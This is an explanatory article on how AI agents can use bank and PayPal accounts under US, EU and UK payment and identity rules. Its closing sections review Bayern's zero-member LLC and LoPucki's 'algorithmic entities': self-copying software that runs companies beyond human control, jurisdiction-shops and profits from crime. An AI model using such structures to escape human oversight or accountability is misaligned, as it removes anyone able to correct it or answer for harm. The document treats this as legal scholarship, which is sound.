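# How AI agents can hold and move money through bank accounts and payment services such as PayPal

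## How money is held and moved, and what an AI agent needs

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions such as clicking, calling other programs or paying, with little or no step-by-step direction. People now give AI agents tasks that involve money, such as buying goods and paying bills. In *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, the law firm Fenwick calls transactions that such systems start, manage and carry out "agentic payments". To make these payments, an agent needs access to money, which most people and firms keep in accounts at banks or payment services. A payment service is a nonbank company, such as PayPal, that holds balances or passes on payments for its users. The rules below are US rules.

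The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) documents 30 AI agents. Its *Further Details* page characterises an AI agent by four properties: it works with minimal human oversight, pursues high-level goals by planning and setting subgoals, acts on the world through tools, and copes with vague instructions and new tasks. A chatbot that explains how to pay a bill does not fit this description, because it takes no action. A bank's automatic bill payment moves money with no human present, but it does not fit either, because it follows one fixed instruction and could not handle an invoice in an unfamiliar format.

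In the older, legal sense of the word, an agent is a person or firm with authority to act for another, called the principal. Researchers whose work MIT Sloan describes borrow the term "principal" when they write that AI agents act "on behalf of human principals". An AI agent can have a principal in that sense without being a legal agent.

### What a balance is

An ordinary bank deposit is much like a loan from the depositor to the bank. In *New York County National Bank v. Albert Massey*, a 1904 bankruptcy case, the US Supreme Court stated that a general deposit makes the bank a debtor and the depositor its creditor. The money joins the bank's general funds, which the bank may lend to others, and the depositor has a right to repayment. A balance of $5,000 is therefore a record that the bank owes the account holder $5,000.

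This matters for AI agents because a debt needs a creditor who can claim it. A bank's software could label a balance with any name, including a program's, but the law determines whether the bank would then owe the program anything.

If a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers each depositor up to $250,000 per bank in each ownership category. A PayPal balance is also a debt, owed by PayPal, Inc. PayPal (2026) states in its user agreement of June 29 that it is not a bank, takes no deposits and has no FDIC insurance of its own. It pools users' money, invests it and keeps the earnings, and users own no part of the investments. PayPal promises to keep the pool apart from its corporate funds, but users have only an unsecured claim on the company.

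Deposit insurance covers some PayPal balances indirectly. Under its balance terms of February 19, PayPal (2026) places a personal user's dollars with insured banks if the user has a PayPal debit card, has wages or benefits paid directly into the balance, or has acquired cryptocurrency through the account. The insurance can then pass through to the user, up to the same $250,000 limit, which also counts any other money the user keeps at the same bank in the same category. This depends on PayPal keeping accurate records, and the insurance covers the failure of the banks, not of PayPal. For business accounts, the user agreement lists only the cryptocurrency condition. A firm that keeps $20,000 in a PayPal business account for an AI agent to spend would therefore ordinarily be an unsecured creditor of PayPal for the whole sum.

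### How money moves

Moving money between banks takes two operations, as defined in the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions* on instant payments. Clearing is the exchange of information about a payment, and settlement is the debiting and crediting of accounts that transfers the funds. The payer can push money out, or the payee can pull it in with the payer's permission. An AI agent may only need to pass on a card or account number to set up a pull, but to push money it needs a way to give orders to the bank or payment service.

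| Method | Who starts it | What the payer needs | Speed | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The payer gives card details; the merchant sends the request | Card number and expiry date online; sometimes a PIN or a further check | Approval in seconds; settlement later, in batches | Yes, by refund or chargeback |
| ACH transfer | Payer (push) or payee (pull) | Push: access to the account. Pull: account and routing numbers, plus permission | Same day to two business days | Often, if the payer did not authorise a pull |
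| Wire | Payer, through a bank | A request that the bank can verify | Each transfer settles individually during operating hours | Not once it is final |
| Instant payment | Payer | Access to a bank account | Seconds, at any hour | No |
| Transfer inside PayPal | Usually the payer | A PayPal login and the payee's email address or phone number | Usually at once between balances | Sometimes, by refund or a claim to PayPal |

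According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Payment Systems* (2021), when someone pays by card, the merchant's system sends the card details to the merchant's bank or processor, which passes them through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank then approves or declines the payment. If the merchant later refuses a refund, the cardholder can ask the issuing bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back through the same network. Issuers also offer virtual cards, which are card numbers that exist only online. A company can give an employee a virtual card that works only once, up to a set amount and at certain types of merchant, and these limits suit an AI agent at least as well.

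ACH, the automated clearing house, carries batches of transfers between US banks. *How ACH Works*, a guide from Nacha, which writes the network's rules, gives payroll as a typical push and an insurance premium as a typical pull. Whoever starts a pull must have the payer's authorisation and provide proof of it within 10 days of a request. According to Nacha's *ACH Payments Fact Sheet*, same-day transfers can be as large as $1 million, and the network settles four times each banking day but not on weekends or federal holidays.

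The payer's bank can return a debit that the payer did not authorise, and Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) lists separate return codes for such cases. According to the payments company GrailPay, the time limit is up to 60 days for consumer debits and generally two days for corporate ones. A small firm whose AI agent gives the firm's account number to the wrong supplier may therefore have only about two days to notice an unauthorised debit.

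Wires and instant payments are harder to reverse. A transfer over Fedwire, the central bank's wire system, becomes final when the Reserve Bank credits the receiving bank or sends it the payment order, whichever comes first (Federal Reserve, *Fedwire Funds Transfer System*, 2014). The two US instant services are RTP, launched in 2017 by a company owned by large banks, and FedNow, launched by the Federal Reserve in 2023. Benton (2025), in *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services*, describes both as push-only and irrevocable, but adds that consumers may still be entitled to a refund from their own bank after an unauthorised transfer, even if that bank cannot recover the money.

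A transfer between two PayPal balances needs no settlement between banks, since PayPal can record that it owes one user less and the other more. A payment funded by e-check, which draws on the payer's bank account, is slower and usually takes four to seven business days. PayPal can also hold a payment it considers high-risk, and it decides at its sole discretion whether a buyer's claim qualifies for a refund under its Purchase Protection programme.

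### Seeing, directing and holding

"Giving an AI agent a bank account" can mean at least three things. The first is read-only access, where the agent can see balances and transactions but cannot move money. This is enough for it to warn its principal that a bill will overdraw the account.

The agent may make payments from an account that belongs to someone else. It might use the account holder's card number, login, or access token, which is a revocable digital key that lets software do certain things without the password. The money belongs to the account holder until it leaves the account, however much discretion the agent has.

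An agent could also hold money of its own, in which case the bank or payment service would owe the balance to the agent. PayPal's user agreement does not provide for such a customer, because an account holder must be either an adult US resident or a business organised in, operating in or resident in the United States.

Headlines can make the last two hard to tell apart. *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, September 2026) describes a business account from the payments company Ant International. AI agents can move money from the account under set permissions, so they direct payments but don't hold funds in their own right. The same is true if a firm puts $500 in a separate account and lets an AI agent spend all of it. This caps the firm's possible loss, but the money still belongs to the firm. A week before the Ant article, *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources.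 Not Company Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) questioned why agents would hold money at all. That scepticism seems right for most errands, since an agent paying a supplier needs permission to spend the money but doesn't need to own it.

### Paying a $120 invoice

Suppose the owner of a small bakery tells an AI agent to pay a $120 invoice from a flour supplier. The bakery has a PayPal business account linked to its bank account. The handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency breaks a payment into steps, which show where a human is normally needed.

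Long before the invoice, someone had to open both accounts, accept the contracts and pass identity checks. If the bakery is a sole proprietorship, PayPal requires the owner's name, address, date of birth and taxpayer number before she can spend a balance. If it is incorporated, PayPal requires the business's name, address and taxpayer number. Someone also had to link the bank account to PayPal. If the owner entered its numbers by hand, PayPal sent two deposits of less than a dollar each, which she had to confirm.

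A payment begins with initiation, which means sending an instruction to the bank or payment service. An AI agent can do this easily. For example, it can read a $120 invoice, find the payee and enter the amount. The bank or payment service then verifies who is giving the instruction, a step called authentication. The process often stops here for a human, because the usual proofs are a password, a code sent to the account owner's phone or the owner's fingerprint. The provider's terms determine whether the owner may give the agent her password.

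Authorisation is the payer's explicit instruction on amount, payee, timing and source of funds. On an ordinary checkout page, the customer gives it by pressing a button. Here, the owner says "pay the flour invoice", and the agent fills in whatever she left out and presses the button. If her inbox holds a genuine invoice and a forged one, both for $120, it is unclear from her words which one she approved.

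The remaining steps mostly run without people. The provider checks that the account has enough money (the handbook calls this approval), and the institutions clear and settle the payment. People get involved again when something looks wrong. PayPal may delay a withdrawal to confirm that the customer authorised it, and someone at the bakery must check the statement against the invoices and dispute any error. The supplier needs an identity too. If it has no PayPal account, it must open one within 30 days, or PayPal refunds the $120.

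The owner can satisfy several of these demands in advance. She could sign an automatic payment agreement that lets the flour supplier charge her PayPal account for each order, so nobody at the bakery would have to approve the next $120 payment. Payment systems accepted payments with no human present well before AI agents existed, but they require earlier permission from a person or firm the provider can identify.

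### Agents with nobody behind them

The bakery's AI agent has a principal, the bakery's owner, who can prove her identity, confirm a payment or answer for a debt at each checkpoint. An AI agent that runs for days without supervision is in the same position as long as some person or firm is responsible for it, even an inattentive one.

An agent might have no person or company behind it. For example, a program could keep running after its developer has died and the developer's company has dissolved, paying for its own servers by selling small services online. It might be able to read an invoice and fill in a payment form, but it would have no date of birth or taxpayer number to give, and no one else whose details it could properly use. A supplier also could not sue it, because existing US law cannot hold such systems legally responsible when something goes wrong, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Agents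 Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

Cryptocurrency wallets are the usual comparison, because software can create one without an account holder's name by generating a secret key, and whoever has the key can spend the funds. It is still hard to gauge how much AI agents use these wallets to make payments. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) recorded a marked fall in transactions on x402, a protocol for such payments over the web, and doubts about whether the early volume reflected real demand.

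What an AI agent can do with a bank or payment service depends on the answers to three questions. The first is who the customer is, since the provider must owe the balance to someone whose identity it knows. The second is who gave permission for a particular payment. PYMNTS reported from a banking conference in November that a bank may see what an AI agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised (*Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Wagman (2026) adds, in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." The third is who bears the loss when the $120 goes to the forger.

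## Identity checks: who counts as the customer

Before a US bank opens an account, it must collect certain facts about the customer, and the federal definition of a customer does not include software acting in its own right. The definition is in a rule under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 added the duty to identify customers, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued the rule jointly with the banking regulators. Banks call these steps "know your customer" checks, or KYC.

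In know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a bank identifies a customer by collecting facts such as a name and address, verifies the customer by checking whether those facts belong to a real person, and monitors the account for as long as it stays open. The bakery owner who wants an AI agent to pay her flour supplier gave the bank her details when she opened her account, and the bank's monitoring also covers every payment the agent makes.

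### Persons and customers

The rules for banks, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Definitions*, define a customer as "a person that opens a new account". The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines a person as an individual, a corporation, a partnership, a trust or any of several other bodies, including "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". An AI agent is not an individual, and US law does not recognise it as a legal personality.

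Customer status does not depend on ability. An AI agent cannot be a bank's customer even if it could run a company's payroll, but a seven-year-old can. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements under Section 326* discusses banks that send staff to elementary schools to open savings accounts. A pupil who opens one is the bank's customer, and the bank might verify her identity with a student card or her teacher's word.

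The definition of a customer also includes an individual who opens an account for an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club. This provision seems the closest fit for AI agents. If the bakery owner opened an account labelled "Flour-Buying Agent", she would still be the customer.

When a human uses a power of attorney to open an account for a competent adult, the guidance treats the named owner as the customer and the human as "merely an agent". An AI agent that fills in forms for its principal has a weaker legal position than that human, so there is no stronger reason to treat it as the customer.

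A person who already has an account at the bank does not count as a new customer when she opens another, provided the bank reasonably believes it knows who she is. The bakery owner could therefore open a second account for her AI agent to spend from, and the bank would not have to identify her again.

### The four facts a bank must collect

eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the text of 31 CFR 1020.220, lists four items that the bank must obtain before it opens an account: a name, a date of birth if the customer is an individual, an address and an identification number.

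An AI agent can easily give a name, because its developer can call it anything. But the name has to identify a person, and thousands of copies of a program may share the same name.

Software has no date of birth, but this would not by itself disqualify it as a customer, since the rule requires the date only from individuals. A corporation has no date of birth either, and can instead prove that it exists with papers filed at a government office.

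An individual must normally give a residential or business street address. A company or trust can give a principal place of business, a local office or another physical location. The address is meant to show where to find the customer, so the guidance also allows the number on a rural roadside mailbox or, if there is no such number or contact address, a description of where the customer lives. The address of the servers running an AI agent would lead the bank to a hosting company, and the agent could be running somewhere else the next day.

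The identification number is the hardest item for an AI agent to supply. A US person must give a taxpayer number, such as a Social Security number or an employer identification number. The Social Security Administration issues its numbers to humans. The Internal Revenue Service issues employer numbers to organisations, but the application must name a human as the "responsible party" unless the applicant is a government body. Foreign customers may use a number from a passport or another government document that shows nationality or residence and bears a photograph or similar safeguard, but governments do not issue these documents to software.

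Banks may now get a customer's taxpayer number from a third party instead of from the customer. Three agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced this exemption on June 27, 2025 (OCC, *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering*, 2025), and the Federal Reserve followed on July 31 (Orrick, *Fed joins agencies in allowing banks to access tax ID numbers*, 2025). The change could shorten the form that an AI agent fills in for its owner. The bank still needs the number before it opens the account, so the exemption doesn't help an applicant that has none.

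### Verification and records

The bank must verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time after opening the account. It needs enough evidence to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer, but it does not have to prove every item of information.

The bank can verify a customer's identity with documents, other methods or both. For an individual, the usual document is an unexpired government identity card with a photograph. For a company, it might be certified articles of incorporation, a business licence or a partnership agreement. Without documents, the bank can contact the customer, compare the details with a credit bureau's file or a public database, ask other banks for references, or obtain a financial statement. Its procedures must also cover customers who never appear in person, which is normal for accounts opened online.

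An AI agent could do some of this, such as answering the bank's email or presenting a digital certificate, which the guidance has allowed banks to use as one method of verification since 2004. But a certificate shows only that whoever presents it controls a certain key, so the bank must still connect the key to a person. Newer credentials that identify a particular AI agent to a merchant don't solve this problem, because they show which software is paying, and the bank needs to know on whose behalf.

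A bank must have written procedures for cases where it cannot form the required belief about a customer's identity. They must cover when to refuse the account, how far the customer may use it while the bank is still checking, when to close it, and when to report suspicious activity.

The bank keeps the identifying information for five years after the account closes. It keeps its descriptions of the documents and methods it used to verify the customer's identity for five years after making them. If the bakery owner closed her AI agent's spending account in 2027, the bank would have her name, address and taxpayer number on file until 2032. Investigators could trace the agent's payments to her long after the software was deleted.

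### Companies and the people behind them

When the customer is a company, the bank must also look for the humans who own or control it. FFIEC's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers*, part of the federal bank examiners' manual, explains that criminals can launder money through companies because a company can conceal its true owners.

eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* (31 CFR 1010.230) defines two kinds of beneficial owner. One is any individual who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company. The other is a single individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct it, such as a chief executive or treasurer. If three people own 40%, 35% and 25% of a company, the bank must identify all three. If five people own 20% each, none meets the ownership test, but the bank must still identify someone in control.

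The second test matters more for AI agents. An AI agent might manage a company in practice, choosing its suppliers, setting its prices and paying its bills, but it could not be the person in control because the rule requires an individual. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a patent case, the federal appeals court read "individual" to mean a human and rejected an AI system as an inventor. Banking regulators would very likely read their own rule the same way. Company law determines whether a company could have no human owner, but an ordinary company would still have to give the bank the name of a human who runs it.

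The human who opens the account for the company must also certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the information about its owners is accurate. An AI agent could prepare the form but could not give this certification. The bank may then rely on the company's information about who its owners are, unless it knows of facts that reasonably cast doubt on it.

A FinCEN order that took effect on February 13, 2026, ended banks' duty to identify and verify a company's owners each time the company opens another account, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy. Banks must now do this check when the company first opens an account, when they learn of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when their own risk procedures call for it. A company that wants ten accounts for ten AI agents at one bank may therefore need the ownership check only once.

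FinCEN proposed on November 17 to write this relief into the rule. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes two further changes. Banks could no longer accept a beneficial owner's individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax authority gives these taxpayer numbers to people who cannot get Social Security numbers. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and work authorization when other risk factors justify it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

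These changes would apply only to checks on beneficial owners. They could affect the bakery owner if she had an individual taxpayer number and had incorporated the bakery, but not if she opened an account in her own name. In June, Sanneh (2026) reported in *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory* that regulators had not required banks to verify customers' citizenship.

In a separate change in August, FinCEN permanently ended the requirement for US companies to report their owners to the government (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). Banks must still ask companies who owns them, but according to Sanneh (2026), in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, they have lost a database they had hoped to use to check the answers. The human's certification therefore matters more, because banks have fewer ways to check it.

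### PayPal and other money transmitters

PayPal, Inc. is a money transmitter in the United States, which the eCFR defines as a person that accepts funds from one person and transmits them to another person or place by any means. The Bank Secrecy Act covers both banks and money transmitters, but through different rules. Neither the identification rule in 31 CFR 1020.220 nor the ownership rule applies to money transmitters. The identification rule covers only banks, and the ownership rule covers banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and certain futures firms, according to the Federal Register (2016).

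| Duty | Bank | Money transmitter such as PayPal |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the four items before opening any account | Yes | No general federal rule; other rules require identification for some products and transfers |
| Identify the owners of company customers | Yes, at 25% or more, plus one person in control | Not under 31 CFR 1010.230 |
| Run an anti-money-laundering programme | Yes | Yes |
| Register with FinCEN as a money services business | No | Yes |
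| Report suspicious activity | Generally from $5,000 | Generally from $2,000 |
| Obey sanctions | Yes | Yes |

This lets PayPal decide more freely than a bank when to ask for details. Its programme must still fit its risks, and most states require money transmitters to have a licence. In practice, PayPal asks the bakery's owner for much the same details as a bank would. An AI agent without a principal would therefore gain little by applying to PayPal instead of a bank.

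A customer who has passed PayPal's identity check must still pass the bank's. A bank may rely on another institution's identification work only if a federal functional regulator, such as the OCC or the Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates that institution. Money transmitters generally have no such regulator.

A company that builds AI agents could become a money transmitter, but the software itself could not, because a money transmitter must be a legal person. If the company collects $1,000 from each user, keeps the money in its own account and lets its agents pay sellers on the users' behalf, it accepts funds from one person and transmits them to another, which closely resembles the definition. If it only supplies software that sends instructions to a user's own PayPal account, it looks more like a provider of "delivery, communication, or network access services", which the definition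 excludes. The definition has other exclusions, including one for firms that process payments under an agreement with the seller, and whether a company qualifies depends on the facts of its business.

For certain transfers of $3,000 or more, banks and money transmitters must also record information about the sender and pass it on. In 2020 regulators proposed lowering this threshold to $250 for transfers across US borders. FinCEN has withdrawn the plan, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The lower threshold could have required identity records for many of the small foreign purchases that AI agents might make.

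### Monitoring, sanctions and freezes

After opening an account, a bank must learn enough about the nature and purpose of the relationship to develop a risk profile of the customer, under the programme rule that CustomsMobile also reproduces. It must then monitor transactions for anything suspicious. A bakery's profile might include a dozen supplier payments a month, mostly made during the day and to the same firms.

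If the owner's new AI agent makes 500 payments of $10 in one night to companies that sell data, each payment may be sensible, but together they don't fit the profile. They also resemble a thief testing stolen card details or emptying an account through many small transfers. The federal examiners' manual lists unexplained or repetitive transfers among its warning signs. The agent may make matters worse if it treats a blocked payment as a technical fault and keeps trying. How often honest users of AI agents run into this is still uncertain, because the risk is inferred from how monitoring works, not from published counts of flagged payments.

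If a bank suspects a crime, it files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. It must also report transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose or are unusual for the customer, if it has looked at the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. The reporting thresholds are $5,000 for banks and $2,000 for PayPal. They apply to the total, so the 500 payments of $10 reach the bank's threshold, and 200 of them would reach PayPal's. Neither institution may tell the customer about a report, so the owner might never learn that her agent's purchases caused one.

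The offence of "structuring", as the eCFR defines it, involves transactions in physical currency, such as breaking up a cash deposit of more than $10,000 to avoid a report to the government. Splitting a purchase into small electronic payments doesn't meet that definition, but a bank may still find the pattern suspicious for other reasons.

Regulators have proposed changing the programme rules so that banks focus more on higher-risk customers and activities. The changes were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster. If regulators adopt them, banks could give more or less attention to accounts that AI agents operate, depending on how each bank rates their risk.

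Sanctions screening is a separate duty. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes lists of people, companies and governments that Americans may not deal with. Banks and payment services check their customers, and the people those customers pay, against these lists. Sanctions also apply to the bakery owner. If her AI agent buys from a foreign supplier on one of the lists, she can face a civil penalty even if she did not know the supplier was listed.

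"Freeze" can mean several things. When the owner of funds is subject to blocking sanctions, US law requires the bank to freeze the money, which generally stays frozen until OFAC permits its release. A court can also order a freeze. Far more often, a bank or payment service restricts an account under its own contract while it investigates. Filing a suspicious activity report does not by itself freeze anything, though the same payments may lead the bank to both file a report and restrict the account.

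Whatever the cause, the bank will want the customer to explain the payments, even if the AI agent can supply a log of what it bought and why. The log may be more complete than a human's memory, but the customer may have little to add to it if she has not watched the agent's work. Firms must take particular care if they suspect that a customer is evading the ownership checks. In its answers to common questions, reposted by regalert.today, FinCEN advises them to consider refusing the account, closing it or filing a report.

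### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, national laws govern identity checks until July 10, 2027, when most of Regulation 2024/1624 starts to apply directly in every member state. For a human customer, the regulation requires names, place and date of birth, nationality, usual place of residence and, where available, a tax number. For a company, it requires details such as the legal form, registered office and names of its legal representatives. Software would fail to meet these requirements much as it does in the United States.

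The regulation covers banks, payment institutions and electronic-money institutions, so it doesn't have the US gap between banks and money transmitters. In any case, PayPal's main EU business is a licensed bank in Luxembourg. The general ownership threshold is 25% or more, as in the United States, and firms must also look for people who control a company by other means.

The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 also cover both banks and payment firms. They generally count a shareholder as a beneficial owner only if the holding is above 25%. If four people each own a quarter of a company, all four are beneficial owners under the US rule, but none qualifies by shareholding alone in the UK. A UK bank would then check whether anyone controls the company by other means and, if it found no one, identify a senior manager.

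Both systems go further than the US identification rule by requiring the firm to identify any person who claims to act for the customer, verify that person's identity and check their authority. How this applies to an AI agent is unclear. Since the agent is not a legal person, the most natural reading is that it is a tool of whoever operates it, such as the employee who set it up, and that the firm should check that person. A regulator could reach the same result by treating the agent's instructions as the customer's own.

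Suspicion also leads to a freeze more directly in the UK than in the United States. A bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before making it. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and if it does, the bank generally cannot go ahead for a further 31 days. An AI agent that relies on payment within seconds could lose access to its funds for weeks.

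### Three applications

Suppose the bakery owner asks an AI agent to open a new business account. The agent fills in the form with her true details, and she reads it, shows her driving licence and gives any certification herself. This is lawful because the customer is the owner or her company, and the identification rule does not require the customer to fill in the form personally. Under the guidance, a bank may even open a joint account using details that one holder supplies for the others. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract is not invalid merely because software helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. The financial technology company Meow offers a version of this agent-led account opening. Another bank's contract terms may forbid software on its application pages, even though identity law does not.

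Suppose instead that the agent finds the owner's taxpayer number in her files and opens an account in her name without her knowledge. The application would be improper even if every detail were correct, because she did not apply. Without her authority, the contract would be hard to attribute to her under the E-SIGN Act. A person who directed the agent to do this could be guilty of identity theft or bank fraud, but these offences require knowledge or intent, so criminal liability is much less certain if nobody intended it. Either way, the owner could disown the account and the bank would have to correct its records.

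It is harder to judge a less extreme case, where the owner tells the agent to "get a better rate on our savings" and the agent opens an account at another bank. Her words arguably allow the agent to compare banks, but it is doubtful that they allow it to make her a customer of a new one. The agent could settle this by asking her before it submits the application.

Under the guidance, having an account in her name does not always make a person the customer. When the administrator of a pension plan moves a missing former employee's money into a new bank account in that employee's name, she has not yet "opened" the account. She becomes the customer when she contacts the bank to claim the money, and the bank must then check her identity. The agencies limited this reading to certain pension transfers, so it does not govern AI agents, though it is a useful analogy.

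Finally, an agent might apply using only the program's name. An honest application like this is not obviously a crime, but the bank could not lawfully open the account, because it would have no person as the customer and no taxpayer number to record. If a human applied on the agent's behalf, that human would become the customer, like someone who opens an account for a civic club. If the application gave an invented human name, anyone who knowingly arranged it could be prosecuted for fraud.

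## Whether a company can hold an account for an AI agent with no human owner

Software cannot be a bank's customer, but a company can, because US law treats a company as a person separate from its owners. It can own property, sign contracts, sue and hold a bank balance. Some legal scholars have argued that a company could continue to exist with no human owner and with software making all its decisions. If they are right, such a company could have $5,000 in a bank account, and an AI agent would in practice decide alone how to spend it.

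The bakery's AI agent doesn't need this arrangement, since the bakery can hold the account. It would matter for a program that is still running after its developer has died.

### Bayern's four steps

The argument comes from *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) by Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University. The paper starts from the fact that Bitcoin lets software hold and send money without a bank. For example, a program that stores backup files could charge its customers in bitcoins and use them to pay for its servers. Bayern suggested that a limited liability company (LLC) could also give such a program a way to operate under ordinary law. An LLC is a US form of company whose owners, called members, are generally not liable for its debts. The members can arrange its management largely as they like in a private contract called the operating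 agreement.

Bayern developed the idea in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), which first appeared in 2015, and restated it as four steps in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019):

1. A human founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as a particular piece of software determines.
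3. The founder transfers the software's hardware, and any intellectual property in it, to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The first and third steps are ordinary business. The second relies on the freedom to make a contract depend on any fact that a court could check. If an agreement can commit a company to buy flour whenever the price falls below a set level, it can also commit the company to buy whatever a program's output lists. Bayern, Burri, Grant and colleagues (2017), in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, a computer program is only an instrument of the person who uses it, in this case the company, so the software does not become the company's legal agent.

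Lauren Scholz argues that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce far vaguer agreements, and that the drafter can make the company's agreement as definite as necessary. That answer seems sufficient for a simple program that resells cloud storage, but less so for an AI agent whose underlying model changes every few months, because the agreement would have to identify which version can bind the company.

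### Whether the company survives

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that this is only a default rule, which the founder could override in the company's operating agreement. The act lists the provisions that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day limit is not among them.

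Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, disputed this in blog posts and then in an article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and Scherer concludes that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless." He also argues that legislatures plainly meant humans to keep ultimate control, and that courts would reject any other result as absurd.

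Bayern answers the first point by citing the statutes. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same law lets a company survive for a time with no members. Virginia allows an LLC to begin without members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member who leaves.

Bayern's answer on absurdity is more practical. Suppose a robot's company buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that the company has no human owner. It is hard to say which of them has been legally wronged, or what a court should do with the house if it declares the company dissolved. Bayern expects judges in such a case to look for actual harm, such as fraud, before they undo a completed sale.

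Bayern has the stronger argument about the statutes' wording, but the statutes he cites were mostly written for temporary gaps in ownership, such as when a "shelf" company is waiting for its first buyer or the last parent in a family company has died. They do not show that any legislature chose to allow a permanent gap, and Bayern cites no court decision about a company run by software. Even LoPucki, who thinks companies without humans are possible and alarming, calls Bayern's reading of the New York and uniform statutes questionable in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018).

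The founder can avoid this problem by forming two companies, making each the only member of the other, and then withdrawing from both. Each company still has a member, so the 90-day period never starts. Corporate statutes often stop companies from voting shares they hold in each other in this way, but LLC statutes generally have no such rule. LoPucki considers this arrangement sound under the LLC laws of all or nearly all US states.

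Bayern also describes a company that has human members but gives them no power. Its founder recruits 1,000 strangers, requires 990 of them to agree before anyone can change anything, and pays 20 of them to vote no. At most 980 could vote yes, so the members cannot change the software's instructions. Bayern (2019) asked on the University of Oxford's law blog whether such a company really differs from one with no members.

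If a court found that the company had dissolved, the company would enter a winding-up period that can last for years, during which it could still sue and settle its debts. Software might control that process, but a bank would have little reason to open a new account for a company that is closing down.

### State laws against AI personhood

Several US states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Idaho did so in 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023. Utah's House Bill 249, passed in 2024, forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, plants, animals and bodies of water, among other things. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, examines the reasoning behind the Idaho and Utah laws as part of its criticism of tying personhood to genetics.

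These laws probably do not defeat Bayern's technique, because the company is the legal person and the software makes its decisions. The technique does not require a state to treat the software itself as a person. A Utah court could hold that a program has no rights and still enforce a contract that the program's company had signed. The court might instead decide that the arrangement grants the program personhood by another route, but the wording of the statute does not clearly support that conclusion.

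Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, is more directly relevant. It would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company and from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts. A Missouri bill from the same year has similar terms. Provisions like these would target Bayern's second step, in which the company agrees to obey the software.

A ban in one state might not apply to companies formed in another. Under the internal affairs doctrine, US courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal management. A founder who wanted to avoid Ohio's rules could form the company in Virginia and still do business in Ohio. Bayern therefore thinks one permissive state would be enough, though he accepts that legislatures could repeal the statutes he relies on.

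### LoPucki's algorithmic entities

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, extended Bayern's idea and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. He calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if an algorithm makes its decisions without human participation and humans can no longer modify the algorithm.

In his view, the company gives software a lawful identity. Software that extorts bitcoins can receive the money without a company, but it would struggle to rent a building or open a bank account. It could pose as a human, but that would be fraud and could be discovered at any time. Forming a company is legal, and businesses are used to dealing with companies through employees who change over time.

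Bayern sees little added danger in a company with no human owner, because software can already do almost anything in law with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki answers that a human collaborator will usually stop short of utter ruthlessness, and that the police can arrest one. Recruiting people also takes time, whereas software can copy itself and form another company for each copy. If ten jurisdictions were each 90% likely to ban algorithmic entities, an entity that had copied itself into all ten would on average survive in one. LoPucki predicted that such companies would do best in crime, where having nobody to punish is the greatest advantage.

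He also thought governments would find them nearly impossible to prevent. States and small countries earn money by chartering companies. If one imposed strict rules, founders would go elsewhere, and existing companies could move.

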